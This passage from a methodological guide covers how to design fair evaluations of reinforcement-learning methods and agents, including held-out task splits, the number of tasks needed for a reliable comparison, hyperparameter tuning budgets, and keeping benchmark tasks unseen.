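Closely related tasks belong in the same set. If one maze is in the development set and a copy with different wall colours is in the held-out set, the held-out maze is hardly new. A task and its control version also belong together, and a task that requires both memory and exploration cannot be a development task for one capability and a held-out task for the other.

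In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes a new dataset and recommends three offline algorithms, which learn from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. To test the tool, they sorted 57 datasets into 30 families of environments and held out a whole family in each test. The tool's recommendations included the best algorithm for 63% of the datasets, compared with 47% for always recommending the three algorithms that performed best on average.

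Two held-out tasks are too few to support a claim about one capability. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on one memory task and by 0.18 on the other. The mean difference is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.08. With only two tasks, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.9 to 1.1, which includes almost every possible difference between normalised scores.

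With six capabilities, a false discovery is likely. If the two methods are equally good, and so equally likely to win each task, A will win both tasks for a given capability one time in four. The chance that it does so for at least one of the six is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or 82%. A report that singled out that capability after seeing the results would describe little more than luck.

The 12 held-out tasks are more useful together, for testing whether A is better overall. The two results for each capability can suggest what to investigate next. If the claim concerns only memory, the evaluator should focus on collecting more memory tasks.

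### How many tasks a comparison needs

The evaluator first calculates the difference between the two methods on each task, then averages these differences. If they have a standard deviation of s across n independent tasks, the standard error of their mean is s/√n. For a mean difference d to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs

n = (2s / d)²

tasks. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.05, this gives (0.30 / 0.05)² = 36. The development tasks can provide an estimate of s.

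| Held-out tasks | Standard error | Difference equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2, for one capability | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| 12, across six capabilities | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| 36 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 225 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

A separate claim of this precision about each of the six capabilities would need 36 tasks for each, or 216 in total.

Thirty-six tasks is a minimum. If the true difference is exactly 0.05, the measured difference will be smaller than that about half the time, so the evaluator will miss a real advantage that often. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 71 tasks.

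Extra training runs can replace only some of these tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.15 combines real differences between tasks (standard deviation 0.12) and random variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.09), so that 0.12² + 0.09² = 0.15². Four times as many runs would halve the 0.09 and reduce the number of tasks needed from 36 to about 26. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would need 23.

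Giving both methods the same starting conditions reduces noise with less compute. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. If the two share one seed, a larger neural network draws more random numbers during initialisation, so two agents may begin in different places even though their seeds match.

Omi and colleagues measured how often small task sets produce a misleading winner. They compared ten algorithms on 57 tasks, each a combination of an environment and a dataset, and then on thousands of random subsets. With 12 tasks, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures 24% of the time. This fell to 15% with 20 tasks and about 10% with 25. By searching the subsets, they also found sets of 10 to 12 tasks that would put any one of three algorithms clearly in first place. An evaluator should therefore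 draw the split at random and record it before seeing any results.

### How different the held-out tasks should be

Held-out tasks that closely resemble the development tasks can reveal overfitting to particular instances, such as a learning rate that happens to suit the three mazes used in development. However, only more varied tasks can show that a method works more broadly, and very different tasks may also require abilities that the method's designers never claimed to improve. For example, an agent with a new memory module may lose a card game because it bluffs badly, even if it remembers every card.

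One solution is to hold out tasks at several distances and report them separately. For a memory module developed on corridors with a cue at the start, the groups might be:

| Held-out tasks | What success would show | Other explanations for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors with new layouts and delays | The module was not fitted to particular corridors | Few, if the delays stay within the claimed range |
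| Finding a door code and using it later | The benefit extends to another kind of memory task | Poor vision or control |
| A card game that rewards remembering discards | The benefit survives alongside other demands | Poor strategy or understanding of the rules |

Which group matters most depends on the claim. For the door code and the card game, the evaluator should either keep the other demands no higher than in the development tasks or add a control version in which the necessary information stays visible.

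Held-out tasks that are too similar can hide serious weaknesses. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) retested three algorithms that learn a model of the environment. The original papers had tested them only on simulated bodies, mostly in walking and running tasks. On tasks other than locomotion, none of the three ranked higher than sixth out of ten algorithms, and they did no better than simply imitating the recorded actions. New running tasks would probably not have exposed this weakness.

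A narrow task set can also lead researchers to the wrong general conclusion. Patterson and colleagues cite the case of researchers who focused on hard-to-explore Atari games. These researchers missed that simple random exploration did better across the whole suite than methods that reward an agent for reaching rarely visited states. Those methods may still be the right choice for the hard games, but the researchers were wrong to extend a claim about those games to Atari as a whole.

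Tasks can also differ in less visible ways, including the source of their recorded behaviour. Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by source, such as people, scripts or trained agents, and compared the rankings of algorithms between groups. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for unrelated orders. Rankings agreed less between these groups (average τ of 0.17) than between random groups of the same sizes (about 0.26). If a claim is meant to cover both human and machine demonstrations, the held-out set needs enough of each.

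Sets of very different tasks are often small. For ATLAS, Chen and colleagues used four new environments, two that required software tools and two that were games. A large drop in the average is informative because the environments are so varied, but two of each kind are too few to show whether the method transfers better to tools or to games.

### One setting for all tasks, or one for each

Tuning a method separately for each task shows what it can achieve with expert attention, while using one setting everywhere shows how well it works for someone who cannot tune it. Per-task tuning can also hide the effort behind a score. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the extreme example of an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. All the learning would then happen during tuning, and the final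 score would not account for that effort.

Tuning settings for each environment and using one setting across several are both still common, sometimes in the same paper. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tuned its additions to ReBRAC separately for each environment, but used one setting per group of environments for its additions to the other algorithms. This followed the usual practice for each algorithm, so it is fair to compare an algorithm with its own modified version, but not to compare ReBRAC's scores with those of an algorithm that had to use one setting throughout.

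Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, compared tuning hyperparameters separately for each environment with choosing one setting for all of them. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small environments, then drew from these results to simulate 10,000 experiments. Tuning separately, with three runs per setting, ranked the algorithms wrongly in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the environment. Using the same three runs to choose one setting across all six environments, then testing it with 250 runs, produced the correct overall ranking every time.

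One agent seemed reliable when tuned for each environment, but did worse than random play in two of the six when it had to use the same setting in all of them. The overall ranking became very unstable when the simulated teams tuned on only two randomly chosen environments, even with 100 runs per setting. A development set therefore needs varied environments as well as many runs.

*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) reports that, for some methods, no single setting was robust across a group of small tasks within one game, though DQN lost little performance when the researchers moved its settings from one task to another. They ran each setting only three times, so they could not estimate the differences precisely.

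### Cross-validation over environments

The six-environment benchmark reduces the effect of lucky runs, but it tests the chosen setting in the same environments the researchers used to choose it, so it is not a held-out test. In *Empirical Design*, Patterson and colleagues discuss a procedure that holds out environments, modelled on cross-validation in other areas of machine learning.

An evaluator would split the 30 tasks above into five groups of six, with one task from each capability in every group. In each of five rounds, an automatic search finds the single setting that works best on 24 tasks, and the evaluator tests that setting on the other six. Each task serves as a test once, and the average of the 30 results estimates how well the search finds settings for new tasks. The evaluator then repeats the search on all 30 tasks to find the setting to release. If the search tries every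 setting on a list, the five rounds add little computation, because the evaluator can run each setting on each task once and repeat only the selection.

Patterson and colleagues cautioned that, to their knowledge, nobody had used this procedure, and that it might have unexpected biases. The procedure also covers only choices that a program makes. Researchers who looked at all 30 tasks while designing the agent cannot forget what they saw, so a final test still needs tasks that were outside the procedure from the beginning.

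Omi and colleagues have since tried something close to it. They pooled the best 10% of settings from each training environment and took the median value of each hyperparameter as the new default. They tested the resulting defaults in five rounds, each with five environments that had not been used to choose them. Across six algorithms, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's default settings and 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning in each environment reached 0.93, so the new defaults achieved half the improvement of full tuning without any tuning on the test environments.

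This is good evidence that settings can carry over between environments, at least for offline methods. The experiment does not show whether a cross-validation estimate would correctly predict the score on a further set of tasks, which Patterson and colleagues were unsure about.

### Evaluation with a fixed tuning budget

Many users can tune a method a little, so evaluating it with a single setting or with unlimited tuning doesn't match their situation. Jackson and colleagues propose measuring performance at different tuning budgets. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter, and these ranges stay the same for every dataset. Otherwise researchers could give the algorithm different ranges for each task and in effect test several methods under one name.

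The evaluation begins by training a set of agents (20 in the experiments) with settings drawn at random from the range. A program then picks eight of them and tries to find the best by observing the return from one episode at a time. After each episode, the evaluator records the true average score of the agent that currently looks best. Repeating this 500 times with different groups of eight gives a curve of expected performance against the number of test episodes.

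One method may be ahead after ten episodes and another after 100, and a user can read the curve at the number of episodes they can run. More testing did not always help at first, because some agents with a mediocre average occasionally had a very high return. After a few episodes, the program was more likely to choose one of these over a better agent.

The budget counts only test episodes, so a method that needs a lot of training can still look efficient. Researchers also have to fix the range of settings before anyone sees the test tasks, since they could otherwise narrow it around values that work on those tasks. If the claim includes tuning on each held-out task, the evaluator has to freeze the tuning procedure and its budget.

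For comparisons that count training runs instead, Omi and colleagues recommend trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm. In simulated control tasks, most of the improvement came within that number, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilise. Every method, including older ones, should get the same number of trials, because researchers know their own method best and can easily leave its competitors poorly tuned.

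### Keeping the tasks unseen

The simplest protection is to keep the tasks private, as the organisers of the first Animal-AI competition did until it ended. This works best when competitors submit their agents and the organisers run them on their own offline computers.

Many language models run only on their developer's servers. The evaluator has to send every observation there, so one evaluation can expose the whole task set to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the data or training on it, but the evaluator usually cannot verify compliance. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has separate private sets for testing these models and for its competition, so that the competition set is still usable if the other leaks.

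Scores also leak information, because a team that submits many variants can keep the one that scored highest by luck. On a test with 36 tasks and a standard error of 0.025, the best of 20 equally good variants will appear about 0.047 better than it is, which is almost the 0.05 difference the test was meant to detect. Organisers can limit each team to one or two submissions, return only a rounded total, and publish the number of attempts beside the score. Results for individual tasks are more useful to the team but make it easier to tune for those tasks.

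Once a team has studied its failures on a held-out set and changed its method in response, that set becomes part of the team's development set. If the team publishes the change and others adopt it, the set is no longer fully held out for them either. An evaluator who expects several rounds of development should therefore divide the held-out tasks into batches from the start and open one batch at a time. A set of 108 tasks allows three comparisons of 36 tasks each. Running an unchanged reference method on the old and new batches shows whether they are equally difficult.

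A set also stops being useful when the best agents reach its maximum score, as GPT-6.2 Astra has on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with one harness. Designers may have to replace their sets more often than they expect. The first ARC puzzles appeared in 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, but ARC-AGI-3 followed only a year later.

### Secrecy against outside checking

Keeping a task set secret makes its mistakes harder to find. LIBERO-PRO's code was public, so other researchers were able to discover that it had given robots the wrong instructions. If the tests had been secret, the faulty results might have stood as evidence that the models ignored instructions.

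Outsiders also lose the detail they need for a capability profile. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation publishes results for each of the 25 public games, but only total scores for the 110 private ones. Readers can see that one model beats another on the private games, but not on which ones. They cannot reliably infer this from the public games, because the designers intentionally made the private ones different.

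Keeping held-out tasks secret is worth the drawbacks when developers have strong reasons to train for the test, as they do with a prominent ranking of language models. For a small academic comparison, public tasks and code are often better, provided the researchers did not use the tasks during development.

Several measures reduce the conflict. The evaluator can publish the scoring code and a few sample tasks, report private results for each capability, and let an independent group inspect the hidden tasks. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the task files before the test. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so outsiders can confirm later that the tasks stayed the same. After retiring a set, the evaluator can release everything.

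### A checklist for judging an evaluation

- What exactly is the claim, and did the researchers state it before they saw the results?
- Which tasks did they use for development, and are any held-out tasks close relatives of these?
- When did they freeze the method, including the prompt and harness of a language model?
- How many independent held-out tasks support each claim, especially claims about a single capability?
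- Do the held-out tasks cover the range in the claim without adding unrelated demands?
- Did every method get the same tuning budget, and did the researchers tune for each task or use one setting for all?
- How many times did they run or submit to the held-out set, and did they report every run?
- Do they give scores for both sets, with a reference method that shows whether the held-out tasks are harder?
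- Who could have seen the tasks beforehand, and who outside the team has checked them for faults?
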